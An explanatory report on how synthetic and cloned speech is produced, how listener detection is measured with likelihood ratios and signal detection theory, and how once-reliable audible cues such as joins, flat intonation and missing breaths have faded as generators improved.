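# How quickly the audible signs of synthetic speech go out of date

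## How synthetic speech is made and how its detection is scored

In synthetic speech, a computer generates the sound of the voice, whether or not it imitates a particular person. Long before computers, between 1769 and 1790, the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built a talking machine with a bellows for lungs and a reed for vocal folds, which an operator played by hand. Today computers read out directions, narrate audiobooks and speak for people who have lost their voices. In 2019 fraudsters used a synthetic imitation of a chief executive's voice to persuade a British energy company to transfer $243,000, one of several cases that Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) recount in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*.

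For a long time most people could pick out a synthetic voice by ear. Sun and colleagues list the early giveaways as a robotic tone, unnatural rhythm and melody, and breaks between speech sounds. Better generators have made such signs rarer. Nobody has measured how long any single sign stays useful, so readers have to infer it from repeated listening tests, comparisons of older and newer generators, and the dates when generators began to reproduce each feature. Interpreting that evidence takes some knowledge of how generators work and how researchers score listeners.

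### From text to waveform

Text-to-speech systems generate speech from written text, and most do it in stages. The first stage prepares the text. Stanford University's *Text-to-Speech (TTS) Overview*, a set of lecture slides, divides this stage into normalisation, which turns "16" into "sixteen"; phonetic analysis, which works out the speech sounds; and prosodic analysis, which plans the delivery. Many newer systems replace the last two steps with a neural network that learns pronunciation and delivery from recordings.

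The second stage produces a compact description of the sound, usually a mel-spectrogram, which is a grid with time along one side and frequency bands along the other. Each cell holds the energy in one band at one moment. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Google's Tacotron 2, whose grid has 80 bands and a new column every 12.5 milliseconds, or 6,400 numbers for each second of speech. The mel scale keeps fine detail at low frequencies, which matter most for understanding words, and less detail at high frequencies, where the hiss of an "s" or "f" is.

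The vocoder converts the mel-spectrogram into a waveform, the moment-by-moment rise and fall of the sound signal, which a loudspeaker can play. Tacotron 2 outputs 24,000 waveform values per second. The mel-spectrogram groups neighbouring frequencies together and omits phase, the point each component wave has reached in its cycle. Many different waveforms therefore fit the same mel-spectrogram, and the vocoder has to supply the missing detail. Errors can arise at several stages. A mispronounced name usually comes from the text processing, stress on the wrong word from the step that produces the mel-spectrogram, and an artificial texture often from the vocoder.

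Speech synthesis in 2026 still follows this chain, with more stages in the middle. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for 14 languages that starts with a language model much like those that write text. This model takes the words to be spoken and predicts a string of "semantic tokens", codes that stand for short stretches of speech content. A second network reshapes random noise in 25 steps into a mel-spectrogram that fits those tokens. A vocoder then produces the waveform.

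Other systems, called codec language models, do without the mel-spectrogram. They use a codec, a program that compresses sound and restores it, and predict speech as a sequence of compressed sound tokens, as a text model predicts words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through one example in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The codec shrinks 24,000 values a second to 75 frames and describes each frame with eight tokens. The first token gives the nearest match from a fixed list, and each later token encodes the error left by those before it. That leaves 600 tokens a second, few enough for a language model to handle. The codec's decoder then turns the predicted tokens for a new sentence into sound, replacing the vocoder.

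### Voice conversion and cloning

Voice conversion starts from a recording instead of text. The system extracts what the speaker said and how the pitch moved, combines this with a numerical profile of another person's voice, and generates the same utterance in that voice. Some of the original speaker's delivery can survive, so converted speech may contain hesitations that a real person produced.

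A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a specific person, and either route can produce one. Text-to-speech used to require hundreds of hours of recordings from a single speaker, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and adding a second voice meant starting again. The modern method trains one system on thousands of speakers, then guides it with a short sample of the target voice, perhaps three seconds long.

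How the system uses the sample affects what a listener hears. It can reduce the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that mostly captures the identity of the voice. Wang and colleagues note that the sample's rhythm and melody then don't constrain the new speech. Alternatively, the system can take in the sample itself as a sequence of tokens and continue from it. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, point out that a sample in this raw form conveys prosody and recording conditions along with identity. Room echo or the sound of a poor microphone can therefore reappear in the clone, and a listener who takes background noise as a sign of a real recording would be wrongly reassured. Cloning no longer requires special equipment, since the ZONOS3-Mini model clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

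### What a folk cue is worth

Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and pausing of speech. Writing leaves most of it out. "You're leaving tomorrow" can be a statement, a question or a complaint, and the generator must produce one delivery from little more than the words. Typical failures are stress on the wrong syllable and odd pitch.

A folk cue is an audible sign that untrained listeners take as evidence that a voice is synthetic or human, whether or not they are right. Many folk cues belong to prosody, though some, such as a metallic tone, don't. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes the belief that people stumble when they talk and machines don't, and calls it the imperfection heuristic. This belief is easy to exploit, since anyone can type "um" into the script.

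Whether a cue deserves trust depends on two frequencies, and the likelihood ratio compares them:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | synthetic) / P(sign | human)

The ratio is the probability of hearing the sign when the speech is synthetic, divided by the probability of hearing it when the speech is human. At 1, the sign is equally common in both and can't be used to tell them apart. A sign becomes obsolete as its ratio moves towards 1, which means a fall for signs of synthetic speech and a rise for signs of human speech, whose ratios start below 1. Forensic phoneticians, who analyse recorded voices for investigators and courts, use the same kind of ratio.

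Suppose, as an invented example, that listeners hear no breath in 80% of synthetic clips and 10% of human clips. The ratio of these rates is 8. The odds that a clip is synthetic before listening, multiplied by this ratio, give the odds after hearing no breath. If synthetic and human clips are equally likely at first, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8 to 1, so the chance that a clip with no audible breath is synthetic is 89%.

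If a new generation of systems produces breaths, so that only 12% of synthetic clips lack them, against the same 10% of human clips, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the chance that a clip without breaths is synthetic drops to 55%. Hearing a breath also becomes less informative. It lowers the chance that a clip is synthetic from 50% to only 49%, compared with 18% under the old figures.

A cue can also lose its value because human calls sound different. If a telephone line filtered out so many breaths that 40% of human calls seemed to have none, the original ratio of 8 would fall to 2 without any change in the generators. The ratio could even fall below 1 if synthetic calls had audible breaths more often than human calls on a bad line. The absence of breath would then be weak evidence of a human, and listeners who kept using the old rule would do worse than guessing.

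Even a strong cue is a poor guide when synthetic speech is rare. If the cue keeps its original ratio of 8 but only 1 call in 100 is synthetic, then 10,000 calls include 100 synthetic ones, 80 of which lack a breath. The other 9,900 are human, and 990 of those also lack one. A listener who flags every call without a breath flags 1,070 calls, of which 80 are synthetic. The missing breath raises the chance that a call is synthetic from 1% to 7.5%, but more than nine in ten of the flagged callers are people.

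Two signs with a ratio of 8 each have a combined ratio of 64 if they occur independently within synthetic speech and within human speech. Missing breaths and missing pauses are probably not independent, because a generator that leaves out one may well leave out the other, so their combined ratio is probably lower than the product of the two.

The discussion so far concerns the cue's validity, which is a property of recordings and is separate from how much listeners rely on the cue. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model represents the two separately. As the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, one set of lines in the model connects each cue to the thing being judged, and the strength of each line is the cue's validity. Another set connects each cue to the person's judgment, and the strength of each of these lines is the cue's use. Validity and use can diverge because validity may change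 when a new generator is released, while listeners change their habits when they find out they were wrong, which may never happen with a good voice clone.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, set out two possible reasons why people are bad at spotting lies: they rely on the wrong signs, or there are few good signs to rely on. Both explanations also apply to synthetic voices. Better advice should help if people are relying on the wrong signs, but if there are few good signs, it can't help much, however well people follow it.

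### Scoring a listener

In the usual test, a listener hears clips one at a time and calls each one synthetic or human. The hit rate is the share of synthetic clips the listener calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human clips the listener calls synthetic. When half the clips are synthetic, accuracy is 0.5 + (hit rate - false-alarm rate)/2, according to a University of Birmingham teaching handout.

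That formula uses only the difference between the two rates, so accuracy can mislead. For example, an invented listener, Anna, catches 90% of the synthetic clips but also labels 60% of the human ones synthetic. Another, Ben, catches 40% and mislabels 10%. Both score 65%, even though Anna calls most clips synthetic and Ben misses most of the synthetic ones.

Scores also depend on the make-up of the test. If 80% of the clips are synthetic, a person who answers "synthetic" every time without listening scores 80%. Some tests also offer an "unsure" button. Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" as an error, which is defensible but means that 50% is no longer the score expected from pure guessing.

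Signal detection theory splits performance like Anna's and Ben's into two numbers, sensitivity and criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds. Impressions of human clips form one bell curve, and impressions of synthetic clips form another further along the scale. The listener sets a threshold and answers "synthetic" to every clip above it. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from the neutral point where the curves cross.

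Nobody can see the curves, but the hit and false-alarm rates reveal them through a conversion called z. It turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, namely the point with that percentage of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about -1. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)

c = -[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2

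For Anna, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d' is 1.03 and c is -0.77. For Ben, z(40%) is -0.25 and z(10%) is -1.28, so d' is also 1.03, but c is +0.77. They hear the difference equally well, but Anna's negative c means she tends to answer "synthetic", and Ben's positive c means he tends to answer "human". A listener with a d' of 0 could not tell the two kinds of speech apart.

A third listener with the same d' and no bias toward either answer would score 70%. Accuracy would rise to about 77% if the experimenter played one synthetic and one human clip as a pair and asked which was which, because the listener could compare them directly. Listeners with the same d' can therefore score 65%, 70% or 77%, so a drop of a few points between an older test and a newer one does not necessarily mean that generators improved.

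The formulas fail when a listener catches every synthetic clip, because the hit rate is then 100% and z(100%) is infinite. This happens often in short tests. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of synthetic clips and to the number of real clips, so 8 out of 8 becomes 8.5 out of 9. Other corrections give slightly different values of d'.

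A deeper problem is the assumption that both curves are bell-shaped with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal spread is often doubtful and can't be checked with a plain two-answer test; listeners have to grade their confidence. When the assumption fails, d' and c no longer cleanly separate sensitivity from bias. In the invented breath example, a listener who answers "synthetic" whenever there is no breath has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, for a d' of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. After generators add breaths, a listener who keeps the same rule has rates of 12% and 10%. Sensitivity falls to 0.11, as it should, but c rises to 1.23, wrongly suggesting that the listener has become far more trusting.

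## What caused each audible flaw and what removed it

The flaws that once gave synthetic voices away were side effects of how engineers built the generators. Changing the method usually removed the flaw, and sometimes introduced a different one. A flaw can have two end dates, the year somebody first built a system without it and the year such systems displaced the older ones. These can be more than a decade apart.

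### Audible joins

Many synthesisers up to the 1990s built speech sounds from hand-written rules. Concatenative synthesis replaced the rules with recordings. Developers recorded one speaker at length and cut the recordings into short pieces. For each new sentence, the software chose pieces and played them in sequence. Sun and colleagues trace the main version, unit selection, to 1996 work by Hunt and Black.

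Zen, Tokuda and Black, in *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis*, a review from 2009, set out how the software makes its choice. It searches for the sequence of pieces with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of target costs + sum of join costs

The target cost is high when a recorded piece poorly matches the sound, stress and position the sentence needs. The join cost is high when the end of one piece doesn't match the start of the next, for example in spectrum.

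If a sentence needs a sound in a context that the speaker never recorded, even the best available piece fits badly, and the listener hears a jump in pitch or tone. Zen and colleagues point out that there are too many possible combinations for any developer to rule this out, and that one bad join can spoil a whole utterance. More recording helped up to a point, but once databases grew to tens of hours, the speaker's voice had changed between the pieces. Apart from the joins, these voices could sound very good, because each piece was a recording of a real person.

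Statistical parametric synthesis, which Sun and colleagues date to 2000, has no joins because it generates the whole sentence from a statistical model fitted to the recordings. In the Blizzard Challenges of 2005 and 2006, where teams built voices from the same recordings, listeners preferred one such system and understood it better. Yet Zen and colleagues conceded that even supporters of the method thought the best unit-selection voices sounded better than the best parametric ones. *Analysing Shortcomings of Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (2018), a book chapter mostly written by November 2016, still ranks unit selection as the most natural-sounding method and parametric synthesis as the most intelligible. Google had a concatenative system in production in 2017. People kept hearing joins for some 15 years after a method without them existed, because that method sounded worse in other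 ways.

The energy flaws typical of spliced and early parametric speech almost vanished in two collections of speech from newer generators. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five small detectors, one for each of five known flaws. Each was trained on human recordings damaged in one specific way, such as by making the energy drop suddenly. The result for energy flaws is modest evidence, because the energy detector was mediocre even on an old unit-selection system. Its equal error rate there was 23%, meaning that when set to make both kinds of error equally often, it missed 23% of synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 23% of human ones.

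### Muffled and buzzing voices

Zen and colleagues describe parametric synthesis, in its simplest terms, as generating the average of similar-sounding stretches of speech. Because a person never says a vowel exactly the same way twice, the average is smoother than any single version, with blurred resonances and less movement from moment to moment. Engineers call this over-smoothing, and listeners hear it as a muffled voice.

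The buzz had a separate cause in the vocoder. Human voiced sounds combine regular puffs of air from the vocal folds with some turbulent noise. The basic parametric systems instead used a train of identical pulses for voiced sounds and white noise for the rest.

Engineers worked on both problems for years. Some vocoders mixed pulses and noise in more realistic proportions. *Ensemble prosody prediction for expressive speech synthesis* (2023) recounts that one group tried to reduce muffling by penalizing the system for producing too little variation over an utterance, and that listeners rated the result as more natural. These changes helped, but *Analysing Shortcomings* describes the output of even the best parametric systems as noticeably worse than natural speech.

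The break came in September 2016, when van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, presented a neural network that generates the waveform directly, one value at a time and at least 16,000 values per second. The probability of a whole waveform x is a product of many small predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × ...

At each step, the network uses the previous values to assign a probability to each of 256 possible levels. The system picks one level and feeds it back in for the next step. This procedure does not restrict the sound to either pulses or noise, and it does not have to average a range of possible waveforms.

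Listeners rated the naturalness of short clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average rating, called the mean opinion score, is the standard measure in the field. In English, WaveNet scored 4.21, compared with 3.86 for a concatenative system, 3.67 for a parametric one and 4.55 for recordings of the human speaker. In Mandarin, WaveNet scored within 0.13 of the recordings.

WaveNet still depended on other software to analyse the text. The next step was the sequence-to-sequence model, a network that turns a string of letters into a spectrogram and learns from examples which letters go with which stretch of sound. *Tacotron* introduced one in March 2017. It scored 3.82, below a concatenative system at 4.09, partly because it turned spectrograms into sound with a simple mathematical procedure called Griffin-Lim instead of a neural vocoder. Its successor, Tacotron 2, added a modified WaveNet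 in December 2017. When Shen and colleagues kept the type of spectrogram fixed and changed only the last stage, the score was 3.94 with Griffin-Lim and 4.51 with WaveNet. Much of the "robotic" sound people had heard evidently came from the vocoder.

Tacotron 2 still produced blurred spectrograms, but its neural vocoder in effect learned to fill in some of the missing detail. Shen and colleagues trained one vocoder on the blurred spectrograms that the first network predicted, and another on sharp spectrograms from real recordings. When both worked from predicted spectrograms, the vocoder trained on blurred ones scored 4.53 and the other scored 4.36.

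Later systems addressed the blur itself. *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech* (2022) attributes it to speech data that vary more than the model can represent. One remedy is to make the task easier, by giving the model pitch and other information about the delivery, or by having it predict speech step by step. Another is to use a more powerful training method, such as adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell generated speech from recordings and the generator learns to fool it. Blurred output is easy to reject, so the generator has to produce detail. VITS, a system from 2021, uses adversarial training and combines the spectrogram and vocoder stages in a single network, so it no longer passes a blurred spectrogram from one stage to the next.

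Negroni and colleagues found that detectors still picked up over-smoothing and faulty phase, meaning errors in how the component waves line up, in many newer systems, though this doesn't establish that a person could hear either flaw. Some human recordings made outside the studio also set off the detectors, which fits the everyday experience that a cheap microphone or a bad line can make anyone sound muffled. Neural vocoders also introduced a new flaw, because the layers that stretch a coarse spectrogram into thousands of waveform values can leave narrow, steady tones. These tones were strong in speech from WaveGlow, an earlier neural vocoder with audible distortions, but absent from most other systems in the same collection.

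### What the early naturalness scores compared

Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, against 4.58 for professional recordings, an early result that people took to mean parity with humans. But the raters heard one clip at a time and did not have to say whether the voice was human. The system was trained on 24.6 hours of one professional speaker, and the sentences it read resembled its training material.

In a second test, Shen and colleagues played the synthetic and human versions of each sentence side by side. On a scale from -3 (synthetic much worse) to +3 (synthetic much better), the average was -0.27, a small but statistically reliable preference for the human versions. On news headlines, which were unlike the training text, the score for single clips fell to 4.15.

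Scores from different tests are not comparable either. Google's concatenative baseline scored 3.86 in the WaveNet test, 4.09 in the Tacotron test and 4.17 in the Tacotron 2 test. The versions may have differed a little, but the spread of 0.3 in the baseline's scores is several times larger than the 0.05 gap between Tacotron 2 and human speech.

The StyleTTS 2 paper made a similar claim in 2023, reporting near-natural ratings, and the VALL-E 2 paper claimed human parity in 2024. Such scores record how particular listeners rated particular clips at the time, and are weak evidence of whether a listener could pick out the machine in a direct comparison. More recent tests often include that comparison. VOICE-H, Askable's ranking of speech generators, compares models such as ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS with recordings of native speakers. As of its October 2026 update,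 it included 26,251 comparisons across three languages.

### Flat intonation

WaveNet improved the texture of synthetic speech more than its intonation. Van den Oord and colleagues found that it sometimes stressed the wrong words when its only input was the text analysis. The network could use only 240 milliseconds of sound at a time, roughly a syllable, whereas the intonation of a sentence extends over seconds. Adding a separate model that predicted the pitch fixed this. A year later, Shen and colleagues judged 23 of 100 sentences from Tacotron 2 to have unnatural prosody.

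Flatness in particular comes from the way many systems learn. During training, the system predicts the pitch at each moment, compares it with the recording and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error. For any single prediction:

average squared error = variance of the recordings + (prediction - mean of the recordings)²

The system can't change how much speakers vary, so it minimises its average squared error by predicting the mean. Suppose speakers raise their pitch to 240 hertz on a certain word half the time and drop it to 160 hertz the other half. A prediction of 240 is exactly right half the time and 80 hertz off the other half, for an average squared error of 3,200. A prediction of 200 is always 40 hertz off, for an error of 1,600. Training therefore pushes the system towards 200 hertz, which no speaker used. The same averaging happens throughout the sentence, so the rises and falls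 cancel out.

Hodari, Watts and King (2019), in *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis*, called the result "average prosody" and tested a way to avoid it. Their model learned to summarise the melody of each training sentence as 16 numbers, arranged so that ordinary melodies lay near the centre and unusual ones further out. To produce a new melody, they picked a random point well away from the centre. They took everything except the pitch from real recordings, so that listeners would judge the melody alone.

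The 30 listeners heard much more varied intonation from this system than from a standard one, with no measurable loss of naturalness. The researchers also made the standard system's pitch movements three times as large, which listeners found at least as varied as natural pitch but clearly less natural. Exaggerating the existing rises and falls doesn't produce the plausible ones that flat speech needs. Even the sampled melodies remained flatter and less natural than the human speaker's.

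Several later types of speech generator routinely use random sampling. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until speech is left, so a different starting noise gives a different reading. A flow-matching model also starts from noise, but follows a learned direction towards speech, usually in fewer steps. A codec language model draws each sound token from a set of probabilities. VALL-E, an early codec language model, and StyleTTS 2, which uses diffusion, both date from 2023. None of these methods guarantees a convincing voice. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) found that listeners detected flow-matching systems about as often as the older sequence-to-sequence ones.

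In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) tested how much flat pitch matters to listeners. They cloned three speakers from 15 seconds of each voice, using the commercial service ElevenLabs and two open systems, StyleTTS 2 and XTTS-v2. They also reduced the pitch movement in the original human recordings to 30% of its natural size, leaving timing and loudness unchanged. Twenty-eight British listeners then rated the naturalness of all the versions from 0 to 100, with the versions of each sentence presented together.

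Only the ElevenLabs clones received ratings that did not differ reliably from those for human speech. StyleTTS 2 and XTTS-v2 scored lower, and the flattened human recordings were level with XTTS-v2. When 27 other listeners judged how much each version sounded like the original speaker, ElevenLabs was again the only system to match the human recordings.

The 2025 experiment indicates that flat pitch by itself can make a real person sound about as unnatural as a mediocre clone, so anyone who listens for monotony may mistake a real person for a clone. It does not show that the two weaker systems have flat pitch, because the researchers did not measure pitch in the clones. The match between ElevenLabs and human speech is also somewhat uncertain, because 28 listeners may be too few to reveal a small difference and the clips were short (the paper gives their length as three seconds in one place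 and about twelve in another). However, the listeners knew that a human recording was among the versions and had instructions to give it the top rating, and they still did not reliably rate it above ElevenLabs.

The team has since measured the clones and reports in *What determines the success of AI voice-cloned speech?* (Bakkouche, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that ElevenLabs came closest to human speech on several measures, though not all. The three systems differed most clearly in speech rate, rhythm, fine control of pitch and resemblance to the speaker. Because these differences involve timing as well as pitch, a listener who attends only to monotony would miss much of what separates a good clone from a poor one.

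The harder problem of choosing the right melody remains. *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes short synthetic clips as nearly indistinguishable from human speech, but finds that systems still don't cover the full range of human expression. In its example, "Anna dressed the baby in the crib", where the speaker places a boundary determines whether "in the crib" refers to where Anna did the dressing or to which baby she dressed. Sampling can produce a lively reading, but the generator needs context to produce the one the speaker meant.

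### Missing breaths, fillers and laughs

Early systems left out breaths, "ums" and laughs largely because the written sentences they were given rarely contain any. Hodari and colleagues note that developers commonly recorded speech in as controlled and consistent a style as possible, since a single style gave more natural output. A professional reading prepared sentences in a studio probably hesitates very little. Some systems also produced pauses that were too clean, such as the unnaturally blank silences Negroni and colleagues found in one neural combination, Tacotron 2 with the WaveGrad vocoder.

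A speech generator could already produce the sound of a breath in 2016, but it lacked a link between the text and the timing of breaths. Van den Oord and colleagues trained one version of WaveNet on 109 speakers without giving it any text. It produced fluent nonsense that reproduced the speakers' voices, the sounds of their breathing and mouth movements, and the acoustics of the recordings.

Codec language models probably supplied much of that connection, though the date is an inference. Developers train them on far more speech than a studio could record. Sun and colleagues cite BASE TTS, a large 2024 model trained on over 100,000 hours of speech. Collections that large are likely to include many people breathing, laughing and forgetting what they were saying, and training a model to predict the next piece of sound does not filter these out.

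Users can also ask for these sounds directly. Lissin's *Naturalness from the script*, an undated web report about writing scripts for speech generators, describes scripts with drawn-out vowels, non-verbal cues within the line, bracketed events and notes on delivery. It also corrects Lissin's earlier claim that the script matters more than the choice of model, because the generator and the voice proved to matter as much or more. As one practitioner's report, it can show that people work this way, but not how well the average product responds.

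Fillers need the least technology, since a typed "um" or a hesitant source recording is enough. Placing them well is harder, because people tend to hesitate for a reason, such as searching for a word, and those reasons are absent when a generator reads a finished script.

### Mispronounced words and unstable accents

Neural systems made mispronunciation worse before they reduced it. Older systems, and the first WaveNet, relied on a pronunciation dictionary that experts had compiled. Tacotron 2 worked from the letters and inferred pronunciation from the words in its training recordings. This works well for common words but is less reliable for names, particularly in English, where spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. Shen and colleagues found mispronunciations in six of the 100 sentences they checked. Raters who preferred the human voice in the side-by-side test gave occasional mispronunciation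 as their main reason.

Early sequence-to-sequence models could also skip or repeat words. These models use a mechanism called attention to select which letters to pronounce next, and on long or noisy inputs it could drift to the wrong part of the text. Tacotron 2 tracked where its attention had already been, and in the same 100 sentences it repeated no words and skipped words only once. FastSpeech, from 2019, avoided most of these errors by predicting how long each speech sound should last and laying the sounds out in order.

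Accents become inconsistent for a reason similar to the one that causes errors in names. According to Sun and colleagues, a system may pronounce common words consistently but switch to an irregular accent on a rare one, and its style can drift in long passages or where the text changes language. Training that minimises average error also makes a voice closer to the population average, which weakens the features that distinguish a speaker or region. Voice conversion generally transfers the tone of the target voice, but it doesn't reliably transfer the accent.

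Listeners in the 2025 experiment by Bakkouche and colleagues judged that the StyleTTS 2 and XTTS-v2 clones of two British speakers resembled their originals less than the clones of an American speaker did. The researchers suspect the training data, which for StyleTTS 2 came mostly from Americans. The ElevenLabs clones did not show this pattern. Similarly, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, found that clones of heavily accented Mandarin speakers sounded less like their originals than clones of standard speakers did.

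More varied training data reduce mispronunciations, but there is no obvious date when they will end, because new names keep appearing and every collection of recordings barely covers some accents. Mispronunciation is therefore one of the more durable flaws, though not necessarily good evidence of a machine, since people also stumble over unfamiliar names. A mistake is informative mainly when the supposed speaker ought to know the word, as when a caller mispronounces the name of their own street.

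### From complaint to remedy

The time between a complaint and its remedy ranges from about 20 years for audible joins to about two for skipped words. This comparison is biased toward short intervals for recent flaws, so it isn't good evidence of steady acceleration. A flaw that appeared in 2017 can't have taken 20 years to fix by 2026, and a flaw that hasn't been fixed has no interval to compare. Mispronounced names, for example, have been a known weakness of neural systems for nine years. The start dates are also approximate, since a published complaint often comes well after the first listener noticed the problem.

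| Flaw | Cause | Remedy | Years from complaint to remedy | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audible joins | Software splices recordings that don't match | Neural generation of the whole waveform | About 20: 1996 (documented) to 2016-17 (documented) | Largely gone from newer generators |
| Muffled voice | Statistical averaging blurs the spectrum | Neural vocoders, then adversarial training | 7 to 12: 2009 (documented) to 2016-21 (documented) | Detectors still find traces; a poor microphone can sound similar |
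| Buzzing voice | Vocoder uses only plain pulses or noise | Neural vocoders | 7: 2009 (documented) to 2016 (documented) | Largely gone (inferred); a few neural vocoders add faint tones |
| Flat intonation | Training for least average error favours the mean | Sampling from a range of possible melodies | 4 to 5: 2019 at the latest (documented) to 2023-24 (inferred) | Lively in the best systems, but not always right for the context |
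| Missing breaths, fillers and laughs | Text lacks them; studio recordings contain few | Larger and less tidy training data, cues in the script | About 7: 2016, when a generator first reproduced breathing (documented), to 2023 (inferred) | Available in some systems; natural placement is harder |
| Skipped or repeated words | Attention loses its place in the text | Better attention, then explicit durations | 2: 2017 (documented) to 2019 (documented) | Much reduced |
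| Mispronounced rare words, unstable accents | Too few examples in the training data | Broader data, only a partial remedy | No end date: known since 2017 (documented) | Still present, mainly in names and less common accents |

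## Which signs listeners go by and whether they work

Listeners explaining why a voice sounds fake still name many of the flaws that engineers have reduced or removed. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) sorted the reasons listeners gave in earlier tests into four groups. Artifacts are unwanted by-products of synthesis, such as noise, echo or an odd balance of frequencies, and most of them lead listeners to answer "synthetic". Inflection covers melody and emotion, and listeners take a flat or robotic delivery as a sign of synthesis. Pronunciation covers accents, mispronounced words, fillers and stutters, while rhythm covers breathing, pauses and pace. Fillers, stutters, breaths and pauses usually persuade listeners that the speaker is human.

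These groups describe what listeners use, which may differ from what works. To measure the likelihood ratio for breaths, researchers would have to count audible breaths in synthetic and human clips. In listening tests, they usually count how often listeners mention breaths, and sometimes check whether the answers given for that reason were correct. These checks are useful but rough, because people can decide first and think of a reason afterwards.

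### Reasons from a test with cloned newsreaders

Gohsen and colleagues also ran their own test, with 30 people aged 20 to 36. They cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders from at least an hour of recordings each, using an open system called TorToise, and generated sentences that the newsreaders had really spoken. Then they cleaned up the cloned speech by hand, removing noise and matching the balance of frequencies to the original recordings. Participants first heard about 15 seconds of each newsreader's real voice.

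Each person judged 24 clips with nothing else to do, and another 24 while watching digits on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% without this memory task and 66% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The same people then judged eight clips played over news footage that never showed the speaker, and accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that having something to watch may help people concentrate. Practice may also have helped, since everyone did the video part last, and eight clips per person is a small sample.

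Participants gave much the same reasons with and without video, and some reasons conflicted. A hoarse voice led some to answer "human" and others "synthetic". One person took a relaxed delivery as human, and another took an irritated one as synthetic. Some thought the news itself sounded implausible or machine-written, although the clones and the newsreaders spoke the same sentences. Others compared the clips with the samples they had heard at the start, so they may have succeeded partly by remembering a particular voice rather than by recognizing a general sign of synthesis.

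### The most popular sign

Warren, Tucker and colleagues collected a much larger set of reasons for *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (2024), asking 1,212 people in the United States to judge 20 clips each and explain their answers. The clips came from three collections published in 2021, so the generators used are now at least five years old. Average accuracy was 73%, ranging from 65% on a collection built around one woman reading aloud to 81% on imitations of celebrities. Listeners tended to answer "human". The majority verdict of three listeners was wrong on 24% to 38% of synthetic clips, depending on the collection, but on only 3% to 23% of human clips.

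San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, used newer speech. They asked 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese to judge 80 clips in the two languages. Half the clips were human and half were ElevenLabs clones speaking the same words. The researchers made at least three versions of each clone and agreed on which to use. Accuracy was 59.11%. In the second half of the test, which used celebrity interviews, listeners also explained their answers, and the researchers reduced the explanations to single words so they could count them.

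A third set of reasons comes from the 22 Americans who judged scam calls for Bhatti and colleagues. The shares in the table are only roughly comparable, because San Segundo and colleagues counted words while the other two teams counted reasons. The last column is based mainly on whether Warren and colleagues' listeners were right when they gave each reason.

| Sign | Warren and colleagues | San Segundo and colleagues, Spanish listeners | San Segundo and colleagues, Japanese listeners | Bhatti and colleagues | Did it work? |
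|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intonation, tone and pitch | 22%, including emotion | 26% | 25% | 18% | Barely, on synthetic clips from 2021 |
| Pauses, fillers, hesitation and repetition | 4% | 18% | 13% | 33% | Yes, on clips from 2021; no, once both kinds of clip had the same fillers |
| Breathing | 5%, including mouth noises | 5% | 5% | 4% | No, it misled people on synthetic clips from 2021 |
| Speed | 2% | 7% | 2% | 7% | Yes, on clips from 2021 |
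| Noise, echo and recording quality | 14% | 2% | 2% | 8% | Yes, on clips from 2021, but anyone can add noise |

Every group except the one that judged scam calls cited intonation and tone most often. Yet in the 2024 study, when listeners cited prosody as their reason for judging a synthetic clip, they did not do much better than guessing. They did best when they cited speed, hesitation or recording quality, but these together made up only a fifth of the reasons. San Segundo and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Mai and others in which listeners mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether their answers were right or wrong. If listeners give a reason equally often for right and wrong answers, either the sign is worthless or they are applying it badly.

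"Intonation" may also be too broad a word for what people hear. In Japanese, patterns of high and low pitch distinguish some words from others. San Segundo and colleagues suspect that listeners who complained about inflection had noticed misplaced pitch in individual words, which would be a more specific sign than a flat voice. The Japanese listeners still caught only 49% of the cloned Japanese interviews.

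### Impressions that do not become a verdict

More than a third of the reasons listeners gave in the 2024 study named no specific sign, only that a voice sounded robotic (18%) or natural (17%). Listeners usually misidentified the human clips they called robotic and the synthetic clips they called natural. This is partly true by definition, because someone who thinks a voice sounds robotic will rarely answer "human".

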